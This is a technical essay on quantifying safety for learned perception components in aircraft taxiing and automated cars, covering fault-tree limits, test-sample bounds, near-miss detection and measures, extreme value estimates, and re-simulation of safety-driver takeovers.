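The malfunction of the alert goes at the top of a fault tree. Its possible causes include a malfunction of the cockpit warning system, random hardware failures and a malfunction of the sign detector. Any one of them is enough, so they are joined by an OR gate, and because they are rare, their probabilities roughly add up. The shares allotted to all the causes must therefore total no more than the limit for the alert. Pai starts from the earlier assessment's share for missed signs, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, and halves it, assuming an average of two such signs per four-hour flight. The detector may therefore miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000.

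At an AND gate, the probabilities of independent events multiply. Two redundant detectors that each miss 1 sign in 100 would together miss only 1 in 10,000, unless similar training images give them the same weaknesses.

Aviation practice normally leaves software errors out of the tree and controls them through the rigour of development. Pai departs from this by entering insufficient performance of the learned component as a basic event with its own probability. Khlaaf rejects such numbers for learned components, but Pai derives one from the inputs:

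P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs. P(x) is the frequency of input x in operation, and 1(x) equals 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The result therefore holds only for a particular mix of airports, weather and light.

The next step converts the limit per taxi operation into a limit per image. The system collects 12 successive outputs and confirms a sign if at least 6 of them are detections, so it fails when the network misses 7 or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, then

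P(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. A p of about 0.124 gives 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, for which the sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten would therefore be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

This result depends heavily on the images being independent, and Pai acknowledges that successive images of one sign are not. Suppose low sun makes the network miss either all 12 images of a sign or none. If it still misses 10% of images overall, the system fails on one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Pai responds that the formula serves only to write the requirements, and that engineers must verify the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences. That is reasonable as long as they also test the limit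 per taxi operation. But Pai's claim that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction" is too strong, because a network can satisfy the limit per image and still miss the objective by a wide margin.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms, and Pai notes that the limits are too optimistic for that reason. Requiring 5 detections instead of 6 would make missed signs rarer but false confirmations more common.

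### The stop-sign example

Hawkins applies similar reasoning to a car that must recognise stop signs, in an example written for the British standards body BSI to show how ISO/PAS 8800 works in practice. It starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and the number of signs the car expects to meet, which together give a tolerable probability of missing any single sign. The frame rate, the braking distance and the number of detections that the decision software needs then lead to three requirements:

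- The component correctly detects stop signs on the car's planned path in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it refrains from reporting one with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

False detections matter because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. The original wording of this limit is ambiguous, and the version above is the most likely reading. At 10 frames a second, the limit would still allow up to 360 false detections an hour, so the car needs a further check, such as comparing the sign's position with a map. The limit on position exists because, if the component places a sign on the wrong road, the car can brake for an instruction meant for other traffic.

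Hawkins then replaces the three requirements with a single requirement that the model reach a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. This standard score combines the share of signs found, the share of detections that are real, and the overlap between predicted and true boxes. Developers have to show that a model scoring at least 0.90 meets all three original limits, which is hard because a model can miss more signs and still keep the same score by making fewer false detections.

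The 95% requirement has a more basic weakness. Hawkins gives no figure for the permissible misses per 1,000 miles, so nobody can check how 95% was derived from it. At an assumed 15 metres per second, a car covers the last 80 metres in 5.3 seconds, and a camera taking 10 frames a second records about 53 frames. The requirement allows the detector to miss the sign in about 3 of them. If the car brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 37.5 metres to stop, which leaves about 28 frames in which to notice the sign. Three scattered misses among those frames make no practical difference. If misses were independent, each with a probability of 5%, the chance of missing the sign in all 28 frames would be below 10⁻³⁶.

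A detector also reaches 95% if it detects 19 of 20 signs in every frame and misses the twentieth in all 53. Unless something else on board detects that sign, the car drives through one stop sign in twenty. Both detectors have the same score, so both meet the requirement.

Real detectors lie between these extremes, but probably not close to independence. A faded sign is still faded a tenth of a second later, and a branch that hides a sign from 60 metres often hides it from 50. Hawkins partly guards against this by requiring the 0.90 score to hold across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. This can expose a weakness in fog, but not one in an unlisted condition. A limit per encounter addresses the problem directly, for example by requiring the detector to find the sign in at least 6 of the first 28 frames in all but 1 of 10,000 encounters. Developers would then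 have to count encounters rather than frames, which makes the test far more expensive.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a detector meets n stop signs in testing and misses none. If its true miss rate per encounter is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

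(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss. The 95% means that a detector that misses at least 1 sign in 10,000 would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

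A good detector can easily fail this test. One that misses 1 sign in 30,000, three times better than the limit, has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. A detector would have to be about 28 times better than the limit to pass nine times out of ten. If the testers decide in advance to allow one miss, they need about 47,000 encounters.

Showing that the aircraft system meets its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure. Pai also calculates a sample size of 26,393 independent images for estimating the miss rate per image to within 0.012, but testing on those images would not show that the system meets that limit.

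The 3/n bound relies on several assumptions that road testing can easily break:

- **Independent encounters.** A car that passes the same 40 signs every day for two years collects about 29,000 encounters but learns about only 40 signs. Frames are worse still. If any two frames of one sign have a correlation of 0.5, the 53 frames carry about as much information on the miss rate as 53 / (1 + 52 × 0.5), or roughly 2, independent frames.
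- **Conditions that match operation.** If 300 of the 30,000 encounters took place in fog, a clean record in those 300 shows only that the miss rate in fog is below about 1%.
- **Complete detection of misses.** If reviewers notice only half of the misses, the bound doubles to about 6/n.
- **An unchanged component.** Retraining starts the count again, which makes a repair expensive to verify.

Similar arithmetic can also show that a component may be failing its limit. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and a detector misses a sign within its first 200 encounters, a detector that just met the limit would do so only about 2% of the time. One miss can therefore be fairly strong evidence of a problem, although investigators must consider how they found it. In a fleet of 50 cars with 200 encounters each, the same detector would produce about one such miss on average, so it would be misleading to pick out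 that car afterwards and calculate 2% for it alone.

### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

A limit on missed objects gives a parked car in a side street the same weight as a stopped lorry straight ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler tried to correct this in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). To compute their score, PKL, they run a learned planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how far the two planned paths diverge. A missed object that doesn't change the plan doesn't affect the score.

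Other metrics use the physics of braking and need no planner. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a missed object by the hardest braking it would demand. For a stationary object this is

a = v² / (2 · (R − v · t))

where v is the car's speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 15 metres per second, a missed stationary car demands about 1.5 metres per second squared from 80 metres away and 7.3 from 20 metres. For objects that do not exist, they add up the speed the car would lose by braking for them.

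The weighting can reverse a comparison between detectors. On the public driving dataset nuScenes, CenterPoint produced 40,172 phantom cars and AB3DMOT produced 36,239, but AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer and accounted for about 50% more unnecessary braking. Across the systems and datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below Kaul and colleagues' thresholds for a critical error. The scores are still crude. The filter for possible collisions ignores lanes, so about 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were off the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend the metrics for finding errors that deserve a closer look, not for certifying safety.

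*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Luong, 2026) shows that detection quality and driving decisions can be only loosely connected. Pham Cong and Luong ran the same detector on 3,376 nuScenes frames at low and high resolution, and passed both sets of detections to a simple controller that brakes for objects in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. They scored each decision, with penalties for braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing the command. The higher resolution changed the score in only 273 frames, and made the decision worse in 39.6% of those. In a larger run on 34,149 frames, it worsened 46.9% of the decisions it affected, and its net benefit was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

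False detections explain much of the harm. In a version of the first experiment that corrected the positions of matched objects, 76% of the harmed frames contained a false detection that the better detector had added and the controller reacted to. A developer who tightened only the limit on missed objects could therefore make the car's braking worse.

Pham Cong and Luong also tested whether existing metrics could identify the frames in which higher resolution helps. They used each metric to select at most a fifth of the frames, and a perfect selection would score 1. With corrected positions, random choice scored 0.12, PKL 0.24 and a risk-weighted count of errors 0.58. When the controller had to use positions estimated from the camera image, the risk-weighted count's score fell to 0.23. An error's importance also depends on the software that uses the output. In 40 of the 79 frames where higher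 resolution affected both the braking controller and a learned planner, it helped one and harmed the other.

These results concern single decisions, with a detector not adapted to the dataset. When Pham Cong and Luong let simulated drives continue for several seconds, the direction of the effect matched the single-step result in 57% of 70 cases, which is compatible with chance. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that ordinary scores based on mAP predicted simulated driving performance better than a planner-based error, which had correlations of 0.78 with the driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions.

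The two findings are compatible. A car tends to drive better overall when its detector is better overall, even if many of the detector's individual improvements have no effect or do harm. Ordinary scores may therefore be adequate for choosing between detectors, but a limit on dangerous errors must take their consequences into account, preferably as determined with the planner the car will use.

### Choosing the limit at the top

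All these limits depend on the number at the top of the fault tree. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how ISO 21448 arrives at one. Developers choose a benchmark, derive an acceptance criterion from it (the stated limit that separates tolerable from intolerable risk), and then set a validation target that tests can check. Three principles for choosing the benchmark are common:

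- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** requires developers to keep reducing risk until further measures are no longer reasonable.
- **At least as good as the existing system**, often known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, compares the new system with one already in use.
- **Positive risk balance** requires the system to be safer overall than human driving. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) links the growing interest in it to the recommendations of a German ethics commission in 2017.

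Criteria for an acceptable error rate can conflict. Suppose human drivers cause 20 serious injuries per 100 million kilometres, 4 of them to pedestrians at dusk. A new automated driving system causes 14 over the same distance, 8 of them to pedestrians at dusk, while its previous release caused 12. An affordable infrared camera would prevent half of the injuries at dusk.

| Principle | Verdict on the new release |
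|---|---|
| ALARP | Unacceptable until the developer fits the camera |
| At least as good as the existing system | Unacceptable compared with the previous release, acceptable compared with human driving |
| Positive risk balance | Acceptable, with 14 injuries against 20 |

ALARP is the hardest of the three to put into a fault tree, because someone must judge which further measures are feasible. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) uses it more naturally, as a rule for when to stop searching for dangerous situations. The other two principles can supply a number directly, but that number depends on what the system is compared with. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines positive risk balance against a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver, a harder standard than the average car on the road. Human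 crash records may also be a poor guide to an automated driving system that fails in situations people handle easily.

Another weakness of positive risk balance is that a total can hide who bears the risk. In the example, pedestrians at dusk suffer twice as many injuries as before while other road users benefit. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes separate acceptance criteria for the system as a whole and for individual scenarios. The new release would fail a limit of 4 injuries per 100 million kilometres for pedestrians at dusk. That limit would also be a much more useful starting point for the pedestrian detector's fault tree than the overall total.

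Regulators have so far relied mostly on the comparison with human driving. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds this comparison in both UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, alongside a requirement that the vehicle pose no unreasonable risk. It criticises both regulations for not making clear how to address concerns beyond net accident statistics. The first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, also use this comparison. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated driving system must match or exceed a competent human driver, so applying the rules requires a usable definition of that driver.

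## Finding near misses and other events that need review

Developers can apply an error limit only to errors that somebody finds. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's driverless cars cover millions of miles a week. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 2 million miles produce 100,000 hours of recordings, and watching them all in a week would take 2,500 people working 40 hours each. Programs therefore pick out a small share of the driving for review, and any event they miss is left out of every later count.

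### What triggers a review

The simplest triggers use the vehicle's own motion. *Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events* (2025), which covers human drivers, counts braking or acceleration above 6 metres per second squared and speeding by at least 20 km/h. It also counts driver-assistance warnings of an imminent collision, a lane departure or a short following distance. Such triggers are easy to apply, but the events they flag need a lot of sorting. In *Drive Video Analysis for the Detection of Traffic Near-Miss Incidents* (2018), only about one in twelve of the more than 60,000 clips selected from taxi video recorders showed a near miss.

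During testing, a safety driver can take over from the ADS, and every takeover is worth checking, although many are precautions. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) studies cars steered by a remote driver instead of an ADS, with a safety driver on board who can step in. Its grading scheme has classes for possible injuries, breaches of German traffic rules, and interventions where the remote driver would have reacted correctly anyway. With an ADS, developers simulate the seconds after the takeover to estimate what the car would have done.

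A driverless car can also send remote staff a request for help interpreting a scene, such as a road closure. These requests identify scenes that the software interpreted with low confidence, so they miss errors it made with high confidence.

Disagreements between components, or between a prediction and what happened next, can reveal some confident errors. For example, the camera may report an empty road where the laser scanner registers a solid object, or the software may predict that a cyclist will stop when the recording shows that she rode on. In the cyclist example, the later part of the recording provides a reference that the car lacked when it made the prediction. Many disagreements don't affect the driving, so using them as a trigger also flags many trivial events.

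Police citations and complaints are few and often late, but they don't depend on the car's sensors. Waymo combines feedback from riders and communities with a learned program called the Critic, which searches driving logs for unsafe, unlawful or uncomfortable behaviour.

### Measuring how close an event came

Traffic engineers rate near misses with surrogate safety measures, so called because they stand in for crashes. Three are common:

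- **Time to collision** = d / v, where d is the gap between two road users and v is the speed at which it closes.
- **Post-encroachment time** = t₂ − t₁, where t₁ is the moment one road user leaves a patch of road and t₂ is the moment the other enters it.
- **Required deceleration** = v² / (2d), the constant braking that would just prevent contact.

Suppose a car with an ADS travels at 13 metres per second at dusk and comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second. The detector recognises her late, when she is 12 metres ahead. The gap closes at 8 metres per second, so the time to collision is 12 / 8 = 1.5 seconds. The required deceleration is 8² / (2 × 12), or about 2.7 metres per second squared, which is moderate braking.

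That figure applies only if the car brakes at once. After a delay of half a second, only 8 metres remain and the car must brake at 4 metres per second squared. After a full second, it must brake at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit for a car on a dry road. Time to collision is also a poor measure of how hard a collision is to avoid. A gap of 30 metres closing at 20 metres per second has the same time to collision of 1.5 seconds, but requires braking at 6.7 metres per second squared.

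Whether the event with the cyclist is found depends on the measure used. If the car immediately brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it ends up 4 metres behind her, and a braking trigger set at 6 metres per second squared does not record the event. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) describes a limit of 1.5 seconds on time to collision as common for safety-critical conflicts, and that limit only just catches the event.

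Dividing the gap between two vehicles by their closing speed gives the time to collision when they are in the same lane, but this doesn't work for turning or crossing traffic. Liu and colleagues use a two-dimensional version for junctions. They draw a box around each vehicle and project the boxes along their relative velocity. If the boxes would meet, the time to collision is the distance between them divided by their relative speed. Otherwise, it is infinite.

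Post-encroachment time covers some events in which the road users were never on a collision course. If a car passes a spot 0.8 seconds after a pedestrian leaves it, the time to collision may have been infinite throughout, yet the car would have hit a slightly slower pedestrian. If the car instead brakes violently and stops just short of the pedestrian, she has plenty of time to walk on, so the post-encroachment time is long despite the near miss. Analysts therefore need more than one measure.

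### From flag to grade

Waymo has published enough of its process to show roughly how it would handle the event with the cyclist. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the Critic flags poor driving in the logs. When reviewers escalate a problem as a bug, staff look for the root cause and route the bug by its novelty, its effect on the rest of the system and the worst severity plausible in the circumstances (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, 2025).

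Grading by plausible rather than actual severity matters for near misses because their actual severity is zero. If the car had reacted a second later and then braked weakly, it could have hit the cyclist at several metres per second, so her case can rank above a real collision that scraped a bumper in a car park. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) graded an earlier set of events using the severity classes of ISO 26262, from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (possible critical injuries). No event reached S2 or S3. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag, and five of those eight happened only in simulation.

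Reviewers then need to know whether the event is a one-off. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) recommends monitoring recurring scenarios instead of total counts. To support this, it recommends that crash records preserve the movements before the crash, the other party's behaviour, the type of road, the speed limit, the lighting, the time of day and the operating domain. Software can help group similar crashes. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) applied k-means clustering, which groups records with similar values, to more than 2,500 US crash records. It then searched each cluster for conditions that tend to occur together, such as a type of lighting and a type of road surface.

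Clustering can only use what the records contain. If they include lighting but not clothing, a detector's failures on dark coats at dusk will be scattered through a large cluster of dusk events, most of them harmless. The table of clusters won't show the pattern, but a reviewer who watches the recordings may spot it.

At Waymo, a risk that stays above "very low" after countermeasures becomes an escalated issue, with a deadline and a required review. Waymo also uses near collisions in predicting the number of collisions per million miles, which it compares with a human benchmark. A separate field-safety programme monitors the fleet for new risks and can suspend part or all of the service. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how many events like the cyclist's would trigger any of these steps.

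Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic on the same underlying model, so they may share weaknesses. If that model responds weakly to people in dark coats, the car may fail to detect one and the Critic may fail to flag the recording. A program that examines a log afterwards can reduce this risk by using later frames, in which the person may be closer and easier to recognise. Waymo has not published how often the Critic misses events that people find.

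### The counterfactual safety margin

Time to collision describes what happened. Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023), in *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness*, instead measure how little would have had to change for a collision to occur. They take a recorded episode and simulate it again with other road users behaving worse, turning up the misbehaviour until the car under study collides. The safety margin is

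λ* = the smallest λ for which P(collision) > ε

Here λ is the intensity of the misbehaviour and ε is a small probability used to exclude very unlikely outcomes. Suppose a car driven by an ADS brakes for a pedestrian while another car follows. If the following driver would have hit the ADS car after being distracted for 0.4 seconds, the margin is 0.4 seconds. If a collision would have required 3 seconds of distraction, the same manoeuvre was far safer. Proximity measures may not have reached their thresholds in either case.

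Zanardi and colleagues tried five kinds of misbehaviour: aggressive driving, distraction, slow reactions, ignoring signs or lights, and failing to see the car until it is close. They used simulated traffic scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection, and ran three checks:

- Over 100 episodes, more intense misbehaviour led to more collisions on average, as the definition requires. In some individual episodes, a very large disturbance actually prevented one.
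- They compared 100 fast episodes with 100 slow ones, divided at an average starting speed of 12 metres per second. The margin showed no clear trend, but the predicted injuries were worse in the fast set.
- They handicapped a simulated driver with a delay of 0.2 seconds, or by hiding everything more than 10 metres away. Both versions generally had smaller margins than the original.

An insurer or regulator can use the method without access to the ADS software. They can get a lower bound on the margin by replaying the car's recorded path, which assumes the car would not react at all, and an upper bound by calculating the best possible escape. The gap between the two bounds may be wide, since a real car reacts, but not perfectly.

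None of these checks involved real crashes, and the episodes came from a simulator. The margins measure distraction in seconds and disobedience as a probability, so combining them into a single risk would require knowing how often people misbehave in each way. They also cover only other people's misbehaviour, so a car that fails to see a cyclist can still have a large margin against distracted drivers.

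### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

A fleet may record thousands of near misses for each crash. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to estimate floods higher than any on record, offers a way to estimate the crash rate from near misses alone. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes two versions. The block-maxima method keeps only the worst event in each period, such as an hour. The peak-over-threshold method keeps every event beyond a fixed limit, so it uses more of the data.

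With the second method, analysts collect all events whose time to collision fell below a threshold u, say 1.5 seconds. They record how far below it each event went and fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a family of curves that approximates the tails of many other distributions. A crash is an event whose time to collision fell the whole way to zero. Its estimated probability, given a near miss, is

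P(crash) = (1 + ξ · u / σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how quickly events become rarer as they get worse, and the shape ξ sets how the curve ends. If ξ is negative, the curve stops at σ / |ξ| seconds below the threshold, and anything worse has zero probability under the model. Multiplying the probability of a crash per near miss by the number of near misses a year gives the expected number of crashes a year.

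The result is extremely sensitive to ξ. The table uses illustrative values, with a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.4.

| Shape ξ | Where the curve ends | Near misses per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere | 43 |
| −0.1 | 4.0 seconds below the threshold | 110 |
| −0.2 | 2.0 seconds below | About 1,000 |
| −0.25 | 1.6 seconds below | About 65,000 |
| −0.3 | 1.3 seconds below | No crash is possible |

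For a fleet with 10,000 near misses a year, a shape of −0.2 means about ten crashes a year, and −0.25 means one every six or seven years. The two curves are almost identical where most of the data lie, and both have a median time to collision of about 1.24 seconds. They differ clearly only in the rare, severe events, with the worst 1% of near misses below 0.30 seconds under the first curve and below 0.41 under the second. With 100 near misses, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.08, which is larger than the 0.05 difference between these two shapes. The fitted scale tends to shift in a way that offsets part of the error, but usually not enough to make the estimated crash rate reliable.

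The choice of threshold adds to the uncertainty. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (2025) warns that analysts often choose it subjectively, which can bias the estimate, and proposes estimating the threshold together with the other parameters. Near misses can also come in clusters, so ten in one queue of traffic are not ten independent pieces of evidence. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval road safety* (2023) found dependence between consecutive extreme events and had to include it in the model.

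I find it harder to accept the assumption underneath, that a crash is the same kind of event as a near miss, only worse.

### Checks against recorded crashes

Liu and colleagues tested extreme value estimates of crash rates at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, where the police had recorded between 0.33 and 2.67 crashes a year. They took near misses from five one-hour simulations of each junction, using simulated vehicles that had learned from human driving. When they fitted each run separately and averaged the predictions, the result for every junction fell within the 95% confidence interval of its recorded crash rate. The shape parameters of the fitted distributions ranged from −0.04 to −0.53.

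The result is less impressive than five out of five suggests. The police records cover three years, so a junction with one crash a year had only three crashes and a wide interval, from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year. When Liu and colleagues pooled the five runs before fitting, only three of the five predictions were within their intervals. At one junction with one recorded crash a year, pooling lowered the prediction from 1.79 to 0.01, although the simulated traffic was the same. The simulations also matched traffic volumes between 8 and 9 on weekday mornings, and the formula scaled that hour up to the whole year.

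The simulator's own crashes gave much worse predictions. Scaled up in the same way, they implied 47,304 crashes a year at the junction that had 2.67. An older simulator with rule-based drivers produced no crashes, and its near misses gave no usable prediction anywhere.

Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, used data from real driving on a much larger scale. They compared hard braking by cars connected to Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many segments as reported crashes did. After allowing for road type, lanes and ramps, they found more crashes where drivers braked hard more often, and the relationship was statistically significant in both states.

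The relationship was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the rate goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. With so many road segments, even a very weak relationship can be statistically significant. The braking data came from September 2025 and most of the crashes from earlier years, so the comparison mainly reflects lasting features of the road, such as an awkward merge.

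Both studies concern places and human driving, and neither shows that a software release with fewer near misses will have fewer crashes. Li and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that near misses should both correlate with crashes and share a causal mechanism with them. The cyclist's case meets this condition only partly. A late detection followed by braking is a near miss, but a complete failure to detect her leads to a crash without any braking. How often the system detects cyclists late may be a poor predictor of how often it fails to detect them at all.

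### What near-miss data leave out

A car that runs a red light at an empty junction has no gap to measure, so its time to collision is infinite and its post-encroachment time is undefined. It need not brake either. The behaviour is still dangerous, because the next junction may not be empty. Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses without a collision, and a count of near misses alone could have missed these events too. Favarò and colleagues therefore treat traffic rules separately, measuring breaches per mile or successes per encounter. Someone must first translate each rule into a test. Imprudent but lawful driving, such as passing a playground at the speed limit, is harder to capture.

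Measures calculated from the car's own object list cannot show hazards that the car never perceived. If the detector misses a cyclist completely and the car happens to pass half a metre from her, the software calculates no gap or closing speed and does not brake for her. Sensors outside the car can help, but only where somebody has installed or flown them. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews systems that record everyone's path with laser scanners, cameras and drones, and calculate near misses from those paths.

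Counts also change for reasons unrelated to the software. Suppose a fleet records 40 near misses over 1 million miles and then 90 over 3 million. The count more than doubles, but the rate falls from 40 to 30 per million miles. If the company also moved into a quieter suburb, the lower rate isn't evidence of better driving. Lowering a trigger's threshold increases the number of recorded events, and removing the safety drivers ends takeovers. The number of complaints depends on whether people know where to send them. A developer can also reduce hard-braking events by making the car brake more gently, even when it should brake hard.

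Developers can reply that they don't rely on any single trigger. A complaint can reveal the red light, a laser scanner's readings can conflict with the camera's, and a rule check can find the school bus. The overlap between triggers also gives a rough estimate of how many events they miss. If one trigger finds 60 real events, another finds 50, and 20 appear in both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 20 = 150. The two lists contain 90 different events, so about 60 remain unfound.

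This estimate assumes that the triggers miss events independently, but one circumstance can make most of them miss the same event. Suppose a driverless car fails to detect a man in a dark coat on an empty street at dusk and passes close by him. The car doesn't brake or request help, and there is no safety driver to take over. If the laser scanner also fails to detect him, there is no disagreement between components. Only the man can report the event, and he may not know that the car failed to detect him. Events like this make the true total larger than the estimate.

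Reviewing a random sample of unflagged driving avoids the problem, but a small sample can't rule out a large number of missed events. If reviewers watch 300 randomly chosen hours and find nothing, they can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that the rate of missed events is at most about 1 in 100 hours. A fleet that drives 100,000 hours a week could still have up to about 1,000 missed events a week.

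## Re-running events in simulation

When a safety driver takes over from an ADS, the recording can't show whether the ADS would have hit someone. To estimate that, analysts re-run the recorded event in a simulator, a method called re-simulation. If they change one element, such as who is driving, the re-run is a counterfactual simulation.

### The procedure

Take the cyclist from the near-miss example again, whom the detector recognised only 12 metres ahead, with the gap closing at 8 metres per second. This time a safety driver takes over at that moment, sounds the horn and steers around her. A re-run of what the ADS would have done has seven steps:

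1. Analysts choose the moment at which the simulation departs from the record. Here it is the takeover, since any later moment would include the safety driver's steering.
2. They restore the speed, position and heading of the car and of everyone nearby. The driving software also has a memory, such as the tracker's list of objects, so they feed it the preceding seconds of sensor data to rebuild it.
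3. They choose what drives the car, which may be the software version of that day, a newer version or a model of a human driver.
4. They decide how other road users respond. The cyclist can repeat her recorded path or follow a model that reacts to the simulated car.
5. They supply sensor input for the new path, either by reusing recorded images, by rendering new ones, or by skipping the sensors and giving the planner a list of objects.
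6. They repeat the run with random variation in quantities they don't know exactly, such as the braking delay.
7. They check whether the outlines of any two road users overlap. If so, they calculate the impact speed and estimate the injury risk from crash data.

Suppose the cyclist rides on at a constant speed, and the ADS brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of t seconds. If the car reaches her, the impact speed is

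v = √(8² − 2 · 6 · (12 − 8t))

With a delay of 0.8 seconds, the expression under the root is negative, and the car slows to her speed with 0.27 metres to spare. It hits her at 2.5 metres per second if the delay is 0.9 seconds, and at 4 metres per second if it is 1 second. If the delay is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.7 and 1 second, the car hits her in about 56% of runs. An analyst who ran the simulation once, with a delay of 0.8 seconds, would report that the car would not have hit her.

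Re-simulation has four main uses, and they differ in how well anyone can check the result.

| Use | What changes | Record available for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a failure | Nothing | The whole event |
| Estimating what would have followed a takeover | The safety driver's intervention disappears | Only the time before the takeover |
| Testing a new software version on an old event | The software | Only the time before the two paths separate |
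| Replacing the system with another driver | The driver | Only the time before the two paths separate |

The first use also tests the simulator, because analysts have little reason to trust a changed re-run if an unchanged one doesn't reproduce the recorded failure. For the last use, developers can replace their ADS with a modelled human, or put the ADS into a crash between human drivers, as Waymo did with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona.

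### What would have followed a takeover

The best-known early example is *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. After each takeover, Waymo re-ran the event in simulation with the software version that had been driving at the time. A newer version would have looked misleadingly good, because engineers had already learned from those takeovers.

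Waymo first let other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the simulated car overlapped with one of them, Waymo used a model of human collision avoidance to generate that road user's movements instead and checked again. Suppose the ADS would have slowed for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the operator took over and kept going. The driver behind had no reason to brake in the recording, so a plain replay could show a rear-end collision that an ordinary driver would have avoided.

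More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Waymo reported 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Two of the 29 had also been real contacts after a takeover, but the simulation predicted a somewhat worse outcome without the operator. Counting only real contacts would therefore give 20.

The results depend on assumptions about how other drivers would react. In one event, a car came towards the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane. In the simulation, the ADS braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour, because Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, whereas an alert driver might have swerved.

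That assumption is probably cautious, but the first check can understate the risk. If the cyclist moved towards the kerb because she heard the safety driver's horn, the replay still moves her there, although nobody sounds a horn in the simulation. The simulated car may then pass her without an overlap, so Waymo's procedure would not use the reaction model. Waymo describes such simulations as "informative, but not definitive".

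Waymo's reaction models also gave a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary. *Fractional Collisions*, by Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) at Nuro, another developer of automated driving, uses a range of responses instead. Its method applies to any conflict between two road users, including those that follow a simulated takeover. The researchers identify who started the conflict and when the other person could first have noticed it. They then simulate many reaction times and braking strengths and weight each outcome by its probability, so a conflict with a 20% chance of an injury and a 30% chance of only property damage counts as half a collision. The modelled person is attentive and unimpaired, following the NIEON driver model.

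Roy-Singh and colleagues tested the method on 82 scenes from SHRP2, a US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving.

| Scenes | Recorded collisions | Predicted with human reactions | Predicted if nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 collisions | 17 | 12.60 | 17 |
| 65 without a collision | 0 | 4.56 | 17 |
| All 82 | 17 | 17.15 | 34 |

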